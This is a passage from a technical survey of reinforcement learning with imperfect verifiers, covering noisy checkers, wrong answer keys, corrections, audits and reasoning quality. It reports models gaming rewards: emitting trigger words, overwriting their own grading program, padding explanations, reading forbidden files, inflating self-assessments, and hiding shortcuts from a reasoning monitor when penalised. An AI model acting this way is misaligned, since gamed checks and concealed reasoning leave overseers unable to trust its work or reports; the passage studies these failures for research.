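On a prompt the model solves 5% of the time, the language-model verifier accepts more than seven wrong answers for each right one, and less than a quarter of the signal remains. The rule-based checker loses little signal on such prompts. It loses the most on easy prompts, where its false rejections outnumber the model's wrong answers.

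The sign of $J$ determines the direction of learning. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, treat GRPO as a competition between right and wrong solutions. If $w$ is the probability of a wrong solution and $\eta$ the learning rate, it changes at the rate

$$\dot w = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\tilde\sigma}\,w^2(1-w)^2$$

Wrong solutions become rarer when $J$ is positive and spread until they take over when it is negative. When $J$ is zero, the check accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so the model drifts without consistently favoring either. Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems with injected errors, and its accuracy switched from rising to falling around $J=0$, as predicted.

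Real runs stop short of full accuracy, although the equation also implies that any positive $J$ eventually leads there and that errors only slow training down. In the Python experiments, accuracy reached 20.8% with an error-free check. With $J=0.3$, it reached 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives. The extra factor $\sigma/\tilde\sigma$ would produce a difference in this direction, because a model that is usually wrong receives more false positives.

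More training may not recover the accuracy lost to verifier errors. These errors weaken the reward signal but not GRPO's penalty for drifting from the original model, and El Mansouri and colleagues prove that training then settles at a lower accuracy. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested this prediction with two small Qwen2.5 models on grade-school problems, and the accuracy gap persisted even with many more rollouts per prompt.

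### How much random error models tolerate

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, reversed the reward on 40% of questions, so that wrong answers to them earned 1 and right answers earned 0. Although $J$ averaged 0.2 over all questions, Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500. It reached 75.9% with clean rewards. With rewards reversed on 50% of questions, $J$ is zero, and the model learned nothing. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed, where $J$ is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

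Part of Qwen's tolerance may be specific to the model and the benchmark. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for true rewards, while models from other families gained little or got worse. One explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had seen the benchmark before, since it can complete more than half of the problems when given only the first 60% of each. Prior exposure can't fully explain the result of Lv and colleagues' run, which did fail at 50%.

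Other models differ just as much in how errors in the final check affect them. With 30% false positives and 40% false negatives, El Mansouri and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B's score on MATH fell from 52.2% to 24.9%, while Llama-3.2-3B's fell only from 52.8% to 52.6%.

The results that Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) report in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* are narrower than the title. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and reversed the test results of a whole group at a time. At reversal rates of up to 20%, the average test reward on 90 validation problems stayed within one percentage point of the clean run's 0.890. The 95% confidence interval at 20% runs from 2.9 points below the clean run to 1.8 above it. They warn against inferring a general threshold from these figures.

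Reversing the check's results for a whole group is a milder error than reversing each rollout's result separately. A whole-group reversal flips the sign of every advantage in the group, so at a rate of 10% the average advantage is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 times the clean one. If one answer in eight is right, its average advantage falls from +2.65 to +2.12, compared with +1.86 when each result is reversed separately with the same probability. If all eight answers are wrong, separate errors make the check accept at least one of them 57% of the time, which produces nonzero advantages. A whole-group reversal gives all eight the same result, so their advantages stay at zero.

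The experimental results are consistent with this. At a reversal rate of 10%, the best validation reward was 0.891 with whole-group reversals and 0.864 with separate ones, compared with 0.900 with clean tests. Plesner and colleagues also replaced the test runner with a language model that predicted whether each program would pass. The best reward was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, though each figure comes from a single run.

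In the runs with injected errors, Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a prompt came up, so the model had no consistent error to exploit.

### Errors that the model can learn to trigger

Egashira and colleagues compared random and systematic errors on one task, adding and subtracting long decimals. Both of their main models started at about 20% accuracy. The next table shows their accuracy after training, in percent.

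| Error built into the check | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers that contain a certain LaTeX bracket | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything that contains "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
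| Accepts anything that contains "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The two trigger words had very different effects because the models wrote different kinds of answers with each. With "Certainly", a model opened with the word and then mostly solved the problem correctly. Soon nearly every answer passed, so the groups became uniform and learning stalled. With "python", the model wrote something that looked like code and made up its output, and training reinforced this instead of the arithmetic.

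To predict which triggers are dangerous, Egashira and colleagues average the advantages that a perfect check would give to the outputs containing each trigger. A negative average, or "conditional advantage", means that answers containing the trigger are worse than usual. How often the trigger appears before training also matters. The phrases "reason step by" and "let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage, −0.13 and −0.14, but the first appeared in 12.8% of outputs and the second in 5.9%. Accuracy fell to 2% when the check accepted every output containing the first phrase, but still reached 89% when it accepted every output containing the second.

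A $J$ measured before training doesn't capture any of this, because it can start near 1 and fall to zero once the model uses the trigger in every output. A lower initial error rate can even lead to worse results. A check that accepted near misses on only one side of the true value made fewer errors at the start than the two-sided version, but final accuracy was lower because the model learned to overestimate or underestimate.

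False negatives did far less harm, even in an extreme case. When the check rejected every answer in English, its false-negative rate began near 100%, but Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and training was only delayed.

A model will learn an exploit only if it also yields more reward than solving the problem. When the "python" rule applied only half the time, the models did not use it and trained almost normally, probably because solving the sums yields more reward than using the trigger once a model gets more than half of them right.

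### Wrong keys and weak tests

An answer key can be wrong even when the check compares answers with it exactly. For a question with a wrong key, the check rejects every right answer, so $J$ is minus the share of wrong answers that match the key. If the model never writes the key's answer, all its rollouts get zero reward and the question provides no training signal. If the key contains a mistake that the model also tends to make, training reinforces that mistake.

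Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute earlier findings that models learn almost as well from entirely wrong answer keys. They found that those keys included right answers. After they re-checked the data, models trained on truly wrong answers scored 8–10% lower on mathematics than models trained on clean data. In a task that turns questions into database queries, human annotators' mistakes lowered scores by 5–12%. The wrong keys in the mathematics experiments were a language model's wrong answers, and scores fell gradually as the share of wrong keys rose, by about 1.5 points when a tenth were wrong. Egashira and colleagues note that performance collapsed completely when Zhu and Kang used random answers as keys.

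The comparison itself often fails too. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) tests this without human judges by rewriting a reference answer in a provably equal form, so any rejection is a false negative. Similarly, if a rewrite changes the meaning, accepting it is a false positive. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of equivalent rewrites. One configuration also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more.

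Models do not always learn to exploit the gaps in unit tests. The standard tests for a set of beginner Python problems accepted 15.3% of the programs that a larger test suite rejected, but only about half of those accepted programs were actually wrong. Training on the standard tests inflated the reward by 8 points and left held-out accuracy unchanged, and false positives did not become more common over 800 steps. Presumably each problem's tests had a different gap, so the model could not learn one exploit that worked across problems.

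When one shortcut works on many tasks, models do find it. In a logic benchmark from Gupta and Joshi's survey, models must give a general rule, but the checker tests only whether the answer labels the given examples correctly. On up to 74% of the hard tasks, one trained model listed the labels instead of giving a rule.

A coding agent may also be able to edit the tests. In one experiment that the survey covers, a small model learned to overwrite the program that graded it. Its first attempts failed and it stopped trying for a while, but it later succeeded and eventually cheated in 99.9% of rollouts, with only 1.2% of its programs correct. This happened most readily when honest solutions rarely earned a reward. In another experiment, only two of eight models learned to do it. The obvious defence is to keep the tests where the agent can't write to them. Similar tightening of a set of agent graders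 cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing task success.

### Correcting for known error rates

If someone knows the two error rates, they can undo the average effect of random errors. El Mansouri and colleagues replace the check's result with

$$\hat c = \frac{c-\rho_+}{J}$$

which equals the true result on average. With the MATH-500 rates for the language-model verifier, an accepted answer gets about +1.32 and a rejected one −0.67.

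In ordinary GRPO, this correction changes nothing, because normalisation cancels any shift or rescaling of the rewards. The method therefore also replaces the standard deviation with an estimate of what it would be for the true results. In Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the correction multiplies every advantage by $1/J$. If all prompts share the same error rates, this is equivalent to raising the learning rate and weakening the penalty for drift. It restores the size of the average update but amplifies the noise by the same factor.

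The error rates of two reward models were estimated on a fifth of a grade-school mathematics dataset, using known right answers and copies of those answers with altered numbers. One, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. With this model as the check, the correction raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy from 52.5% to 59.2%. The other gains in mathematics with Dr. GRPO were between 2.3 and 4.5 points. In programming, where the reward model accepted 53% of wrong programs, accuracy rose by 1.5 points for one model and 0.1 for another.

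The method assumes that $J$ is positive and that errors do not depend on the answer's content. Multiplying by a positive number can't reverse the sign of an advantage, so a wrong answer that always passes still gains probability. A related correction failed on Zhu and Kang's wrong keys even when it used the true error rates. According to Gupta and Joshi, nobody has tested either correction against an exploitable false positive. Error rates measured on altered copies of right answers may poorly predict the check's errors on what the model writes after training against it.

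### A second verifier for rejected answers

Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, so another option is to recheck the answers they reject with a learned verifier. In one audit, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. TinyV, which runs a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier only after a rejection, improved accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer.

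The second verifier can only turn rejections into acceptances, so it removes false negatives and adds false positives. Suppose the language-model verifier from MATH-500 reviews everything that the rule-based checker rejects, with the same error rates as before. The false-negative rate falls from 10.4% to 1.7%, but the false-positive rate rises from zero to 33.6%. $J$ drops from 0.90 to 0.65, so the combined check is worse than the rule-based checker alone. At this recall, the second verifier would raise $J$ only if it accepted fewer than about 8.7% of wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi note that TinyV's own false-positive rate is unknown.

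This kind of appeal also lets a learned verifier's exploitable errors back into the final check, where no gate stops them. A more cautious version sends about 10% of the rejections to the second verifier and uses its verdicts only to estimate the false-negative rate. When false negatives depended on format, this version raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2%.

### Auditing accepted answers

Moya and colleagues, who proved that accepted errors cannot be identified from the training record, propose auditing some accepted answers against ground truth. Their method finds the direction in parameter space that makes the audited errors less likely. It then removes the part of that direction that would change the overall acceptance rate and adds the rest to the ordinary update. If the check accepts every right answer, any probability that this correction takes from accepted errors goes to right answers.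 Without the removal step, the correction can suppress right answers along with the errors, as it did at first in one of their simulations.

One experiment tested this on a small language model that had to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The check covered only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a wrong answer as a hint, with only those two digits correct. At the start, about 30% of the model's answers were correct and another 30% were copied from the hint. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the check accepted 99.4% of the answers, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers raised the share of correct answers to 95.2%, and auditing all of them raised it to 97.2%.

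This was a favourable test because a single shortcut explained nearly all the accepted errors, so any audited example represented the rest. The proof assumes that the audits cover every error the model produces, and a varied set of rare errors would be much harder to cover. Checking a quarter of the accepted answers would also be expensive if experts had to do it.

Egashira and colleagues tried a simpler arrangement, switching to a perfect check at regular intervals. Using it once every ten steps recovered most of the accuracy lost to the milder errors, but they had to use it every second step to prevent the "python" collapse. In most cases the model kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work.

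### Learning only from rejections

A failed unit test proves that a program is wrong, but a program can pass its tests and still be wrong. Xu, He and colleagues (2026) measured this for Qwen3-4B in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*. The public tests on CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems, never rejected a correct program, but 20.7% of the programs that passed were wrong. On another programming set, the figure was 64.5%.

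The method, NOPO, makes rejected answers less likely and never directly rewards accepted ones. The penalty on an answer fades once its probability has fallen well below what the original model gave it. NOPO also multiplies the penalties in each group of answers by the share that passed. If 4 of 16 answers pass, the 12 rejected ones get a quarter of the full penalty. If none pass, NOPO skips the update, because penalizing every answer doesn't show the model what to do instead.

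The table shows the percentage of CodeContests problems that Qwen3-4B solved at least once in a given number of attempts.

| Training | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 512 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 41.2 | 51.1 |
| GRPO on the public tests | 37.2 | 43.8 | 48.5 |
| NOPO | 26.9 | 50.5 | 67.0 |

NOPO widened the range of problems the model could solve, but barely improved its success rate on a single attempt. GRPO did much better on single attempts, despite the false positives in its reward. NOPO therefore suits settings where the model can try many times and something else can pick out the right program.

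NOPO also needs a check that catches most failures. On olympiad mathematics, the model served as its own verifier, and 95.8% of its rejections were justified, but it flagged only 12.5% of the wrong answers. NOPO scored 75.3% there with 16 attempts, against 74.4% for GRPO, and scored slightly below GRPO with the larger Qwen3-8B. A shortcut that always passes the check never receives a penalty, and it can gain some of the probability that rejected answers lose. Rule-based answer checkers seldom accept wrong answers but often reject right ones, so NOPO would rely on their rejections even though their acceptances are more trustworthy.

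### When a learned judge decides the final result

Essays, medical advice and most written proofs have no independent check, so developers often use a language model to judge whether the result is good. Gating on that judgment still keeps a separate step judge's errors out of the advantages, but not the final judge's errors. Suppose that in the earlier group of four solutions, the final judge accepts only B, which is correct, and C, which is wrong. C then gets an advantage of +1 and A, which is correct, gets −1, whatever scores the step judge gave them.

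Using a partial gate with two judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If each approves 20% of bad answers and their mistakes are independent, both approve 4%. If they make all the same mistakes, both approve 20%, and the gate adds nothing. Judges' mistakes tend to overlap a great deal. In one measurement cited by Gupta and Joshi, nine leading models together provided about as much information as two independent votes.

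Final judges are as exploitable as the process scores that caused the earlier collapses. In one run, 94% of a model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted as a correct answer. In another study, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers. Training judges to reject text known to fool them prevented these collapses, but a new search found other text that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time.

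A more accurate judge helps, up to a point. In one comparison, judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made the model worse than before training, while those with 92% or more improved it. But even an accurate judge can apply the wrong standard. When a model trained on medical questions against a list of grading criteria, a weak judge increasingly gave credit for criteria that the answers didn't meet. A strong judge showed no such trend, yet judges that compared the answers without the list still preferred the model from before this training on 78.4% of prompts.

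Some methods use the model's own majority answer as the answer key, which fails once the model settles on a wrong answer. Where true answers are available, even a few can help if they are for the right problems. In one experiment with such a method, true labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose those problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random.

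## When correct answers come from bad reasoning

An error-free terminal check would remove the problems caused by wrong keys, weak tests and unreliable judges, but it still wouldn't assess how the model reached its answer. In the coat example, suppose the model misreads the price as $100, takes off 25% and forgets the later rise. It still gets the correct answer of $75, so the rollout receives the same advantage as the correct solution, and the update makes all of its steps more likely.

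Models often reach correct answers through faulty reasoning. Even on grade-school math problems, when Uesato and colleagues' outcome-trained model answered correctly, its reasoning contained a faulty step about a fifth of the time. Researchers disagree about whether further training on outcomes makes this less common.

### The case that outcome rewards favour sound reasoning

Sound reasoning usually reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning, so a reward for right answers should favour it on average. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* turns this idea into a theorem about GRPO. Let $h$ be the share of rollouts with sound reasoning, $\alpha$ the chance that sound reasoning gives a right answer, and $\beta$ the same chance for unsound reasoning. The average reward is $h\alpha + (1-h)\beta$. Subtracting it from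 $\alpha$ and from $\beta$, and dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma$, gives the average advantages:

$$\mathbb{E}[A\mid \text{sound}] = \frac{(1-h)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[A\mid \text{unsound}] = -\frac{h(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

If $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, the first is positive and the second negative, so training makes sound reasoning more likely. The proof also needs a large group that contains both right and wrong answers.

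Suppose 40% of rollouts contain sound reasoning and 90% of those reach the right answer, while 30% of the others reach it by luck. Sound rollouts then get an average advantage of +0.72 and unsound ones −0.48, so training makes unsound reasoning less likely, but only because it so often leads to wrong answers. A third of the right answers still come from unsound reasoning, and each of these gets +0.92, the same as any other right answer.

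The theorem treats all unsound reasoning as one class, but some kinds can get a higher average advantage than sound reasoning. In the same example, a rare shortcut that gives the right answer 95% of the time would get +0.82. Training would favour the shortcut, and if it spread far enough, $\beta$ would exceed $\alpha$ and the assumption would fail. The paper accepts that the assumption can fail, because a bias from earlier training may happen to produce right answers, and suggests using human feedback or examples from outside the model.

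Its experiments compare Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained on outcomes with DAPO. Given enough attempts per problem, the untrained model solves at least as many problems as the trained one. Yue and colleagues had taken this pattern as a sign that outcome training only makes existing solutions easier to sample. But when an attempt counts as a success only if its reasoning is also correct, the trained model stays ahead on the AIME 2024 and 2025 competitions at every number of attempts up to 1,024. Its advantage is less clear on two easier benchmarks, and it has none on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

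An 8-billion-parameter language model judged each solution's reasoning several times, and the researchers checked some of the hardest cases by hand. Neither model was trained against this judge, so exploitation is unlikely to explain the gap, though the judge may still be biased toward the tidier style of a trained model.

The researchers also repeated the DAPO training themselves and tracked the share of right answers that had correct reasoning. This share rose from the first steps, but after 180 steps, when nearly all answers to the easier training questions were right, a substantial fraction of the solutions still contained flawed reasoning. The formula suggests that the pressure towards better reasoning disappears while flaws remain if flawed solutions also reach the right answer almost every time, because $\alpha - \beta$ is then close to zero and most groups are uniform.

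### Reasoning that the answer does not depend on

A model can also write reasoning that has little to do with its answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) develops two measures to detect this.

Causal importance of reasoning (CIR) tests whether the model uses what it writes. The test cuts the reasoning off after $k$ of its $T$ tokens, makes the model answer at once, and records the probability $p_k$ of the answer that it eventually gave. It then compares $p_k$ with $p_T$, the probability after the full reasoning, and averages over all the cut-off points:

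$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Here, each distribution is over whether the model gives that answer. CIR is near zero if the model is as confident in its answer before the reasoning as after it.

Sufficiency of reasoning (SR) tests whether a reader could follow the reasoning. A program deletes the final answer from the text, and GPT-4o-mini tries to answer twice, once with the original question and once with only the reasoning. SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. The test is lenient because reasoning can pass with steps missing.

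Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with outcome rewards on 40 kinds of puzzle. CIR fell on 19 of them and SR on 17. On 18 puzzles, CIR ended below 0.1, meaning the model's answer was more or less fixed before it wrote any reasoning. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

They then trained the model to answer without any reasoning. On puzzles where both measures had ended below 0.15, this worked about 5 points better on average than training with reasoning. On the others, training with reasoning was 18 points better. So the reasoning on the first set of puzzles mostly didn't help the model answer correctly, and outcome training didn't reward the model for improving it.

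These results fit the theorem better than they appear to. If the answer doesn't depend on the written reasoning, sound and unsound reasoning are about equally likely to accompany a right answer, so $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are nearly equal. The two sets of experiments also differ in difficulty. A competition problem usually requires written work, but a small model can learn to rotate a matrix without it.

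Two remedies worked, one of which was to fine-tune the model on a stronger model's explanations before outcome training. Yu and colleagues tried this on eight puzzles where the model did almost no useful reasoning, using explanations from o3-mini that left out the final answers. With 64 explanations, CIR after outcome training was about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and SR was about 0.65 instead of less than 0.1. Larger sets of explanations also raised accuracy, from about 30% to between 50% and 63%.

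The other remedy was to add CIR or SR to the outcome reward, which improved the reasoning and kept accuracy about the same. A model could raise its SR just by repeating the question in its reasoning, but the gains remained when a stricter version of the test removed paraphrases of the question.

However, the added reward is not gated on correctness, so at the weight that worked best, a wrong answer with an SR of 1 gets as much reward as a right answer with an SR of 0. Multiplying SR by the result of the answer check would prevent this, but would leave the reasoning in failed attempts untrained.

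### A task where the right reasons are known

Both studies needed a language model to judge at least part of the reasoning. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by using a task where a program can compute the right reasons exactly.

The task is to explain why an access policy, which is a list of rules, allows or blocks an AI agent's use of a tool. Each request has ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and any earlier violations, giving 124,416 possible requests. For each request, a program finds every minimal sufficient reason, meaning a set of features whose values are enough to determine the decision, but would not be enough if any feature were removed.

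The model states the decision and cites the features behind it. Precision is the share of cited features that belong to at least one minimal reason, and recall is the largest share of any single minimal reason that the cited features cover. The exact reward combines the two in an $F_1$ score and subtracts penalties for a wrong decision or an overlong explanation.

Suppose exactly three features determine a decision. An explanation that cites only those features gets a score of 1. One that cites those three and five others has perfect recall but a precision of 3/8, so it gets 0.55.

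Before any training, Arunkumar and colleagues tested simpler rewards on pairs of explanations of different quality. They measured selection error, the chance that a reward scores the worse explanation higher, counting ties as half. A reward for the decision alone had an error of 0.504, no better than chance, because good and bad explanations can both state the right decision. A sufficiency reward, based only on whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision, had an error of 0.208. It gives full marks to an explanation that cites every feature.

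They then trained Qwen3-4B for 150 steps with each reward, in groups of eight. The table gives the exact score on 96 requests under policies the model had not seen in training. The score before this training was 0.731. Where a row has two figures, they come from runs with different random seeds.

| Reward during training | Exact score afterwards |
|---|---|
| Exact reward for the cited reasons | 0.838, 0.905 |
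| Same, with a language model reading the citations | 0.865 |
| Same, computed from a policy with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Same, with random errors in 5% of the features | 0.821 |
| Same, with random errors in 15% of the features | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Right decision only | 0.714 |
| Recall without precision | 0.692 |
| Sufficiency of the cited features | 0.667, 0.639 |

The exact reward averaged 0.871, so the model was able to learn better explanations. It learned almost nothing from the reward for decisions alone, because nearly every rollout already had the right decision, and 137 of the 150 steps had a uniform group and no update. The fall from 0.731 to 0.714 is within the margin of error.

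In the first run with the sufficiency reward, the model's own reward on the unseen policies reached 0.940 while the exact score fell to 0.667, because the model padded its explanations with irrelevant features. The recall reward led to the same padding.

An outcome gate would not have prevented this, because it blocks only verifier errors that come with wrong answers, and padding does not make the answer wrong. Multiplying the sufficiency score by the correctness of the decision leaves the score unchanged when the decision is right, as it nearly always was here.

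Claude Haiku, the language model, did well as a judge, but it only had to read an explanation and list the features it cited. The program still decided whether those were the right features. That is far easier than judging whether a mathematical argument is valid, so this run provides little evidence about language models that must judge reasoning for themselves. It does show the value of checking a judge's rankings in advance. The judge's scores had looked generous at the start of training, and the researchers informally expected the model being trained to exploit them, but the judge's selection error was only 0.090.

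Arunkumar and colleagues found that selection error, multiplied by the share of steps that produced an update, predicted most of the damage. When this product was the same, rewards that overrate explanations did 2.3 times as much damage as rewards that underrate them. They fitted this relation after the first runs, and its coefficients changed when they repeated the work with different software. The sufficiency reward did harm relative to the exact reward in all ten repeat runs, but the harm ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally. Five planned attempts to explain the difference failed.

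The repeats also suggest that the reward for decisions is less harmless than it first appeared. In one of them, training on it lowered performance by 0.094, as much as training on the sufficiency reward did, although the decision reward itself stayed near perfect. Evidently, a run with few updates can still drift without the reward showing it.

The experiment covers one narrow task and models with at most 4 billion parameters, and several rows of the table come from a single run. The exact score measures whether the cited features determine what the policy does, not how the model reached its decision. A model could decide first and find the right features afterwards.

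### A verifier that invents faults

Learned verifiers can themselves give right verdicts for bad reasons. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, met this problem when they trained a model to grade mathematical proofs. The verifier lists the faults it finds and gives the proof a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. If $s$ is an expert's score and $s'$ the verifier's, its reward was at first

$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

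provided that the response followed the required format. The score plays the part of the final answer here, and the list of faults plays the part of the reasoning. If an expert had given a proof 0, the verifier could earn the full reward by inventing a fault and also giving it 0.

To fix this, they trained a second learned verifier on experts' ratings of these critiques. It checks whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score. The reward became $R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}}$, where $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the second verifier's rating. *HaPRL* uses the same product gate to rank correct answers, but here it is used to train a verifier. A critique that invents a fault now receives no reward if the second verifier detects it, and a completely wrong score receives no reward even if the critique is good.

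The average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before. The second verifier supplied both the quality ratings and the reward, so some of the rise may reflect its biases. A developer who tracked only the accuracy of the verifier's scores would have seen no difference between the two versions.

Shao and colleagues then used the verifier's score as the reward for a model that writes proofs. This works without an answer key but reintroduces the risks of a learned reward. They limited these risks by retraining the verifier on new proofs as that model improved. Human experts marked the best proofs from a large search and judged five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad fully solved. The expert marks are much better evidence than the verifier's scores, although they cover only heavily selected proofs.

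### Honesty and permission

Checking the final result cannot train a model toward goals that don't affect that result, such as assessing its own proofs accurately. When Shao and colleagues prompted the model to write a proof and then assess it, the model tended to rate the proof as correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws.

They made honest self-assessment part of the reward. The proof's score has a weight of 0.76 and the self-assessment 0.24. The self-assessment is rewarded only if its score agrees with the verifier's and the faults it reports are real. A correct proof with an accurate assessment therefore receives 1. A worthless proof receives 0.24 if the model describes its faults accurately and nothing if the model calls it complete. If the model can describe the faults, admitting them gives a higher expected reward whenever it estimates that the proof is more likely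 to be worthless than correct. A correct proof still adds more reward than an accurate assessment, so the model has little incentive to write bad proofs and admit their faults.

A similar problem arises when an agent exceeds its permissions. An agent that repairs a program by reading a forbidden file passes the same unit tests as one that follows the rules. Suppose three of eight attempts pass, and two of the three opened the forbidden file. If the tests are the only source of reward, all three attempts get an advantage of +1.29, and the update makes the agent more likely to open the file.

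A log of the agent's actions often lets a program detect the violation. There are two obvious ways to use it:

- Subtracting 0.5 from the reward for a violation leaves the two offenders with 0.5, which is still above the 0 that honest failures get. Their advantage is +0.71, so the update still reinforces the violation.
- Counting a violation as a failure gives the honest success +2.65 and the offenders −0.38. The permission check has become part of the terminal check.

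The second rule keeps the protection of outcome gating as long as the log is complete. But if every success in a group involves a violation, the whole group scores zero and the model learns nothing from it.

Many process goals can't be checked against such a log. Deciding whether an agent's report misleads its user, or whether it mentions an important doubt, usually takes a learned verifier. Even a strict outcome gate doesn't solve this, because a correct final outcome doesn't show that the process goal was met. The developer must either leave the goal out of the reward or accept the verifier's errors.

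### Penalising what the model writes

Models often describe a shortcut in their written reasoning before they take it, so that text seems useful for catching bad conduct. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that shows the risk of putting direct training pressure on the reasoning text.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures showing that terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The first figure alone would look like success. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

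If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, every 100 at the start would have become 126 by the end. Silent shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. This estimate is rough because signs of hacking are not confirmed cases, but it suggests that the 61% figure mostly measures a change in vocabulary, and that a monitor searching for suspicious words would have badly misjudged the trend.

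When training penalises a model for describing a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut and losing its reward, or by keeping both and no longer writing about the shortcut. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so penalising the text likely caused the decline in mentions when the grader could see it.

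Apart from accuracy, an argument for outcome gating is that a reward based only on the final result gives the model no direct incentive to hide a shortcut in its reasoning. But it also gives no incentive to disclose one, and the puzzle experiments showed that reasoning can become uninformative even when it isn't penalized.

Rewards for good reasoning also influence what a model writes, but in a different way. Yu and colleagues rewarded reasoning that a reader could follow, and Shao and colleagues rewarded accurate admissions of error, so neither method rewards a model for leaving out its faults. But neither experiment tested whether the trained models concealed anything. Arunkumar and colleagues cite earlier work in which models learned to obscure their explanations under strong pressure from a judge that read them.

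A learned verifier can also read the reasoning without affecting the advantage, as the judge did in the AIME experiments. If it finds a shortcut, developers can fix the test that rewarded it without penalizing the reasoning that revealed it.
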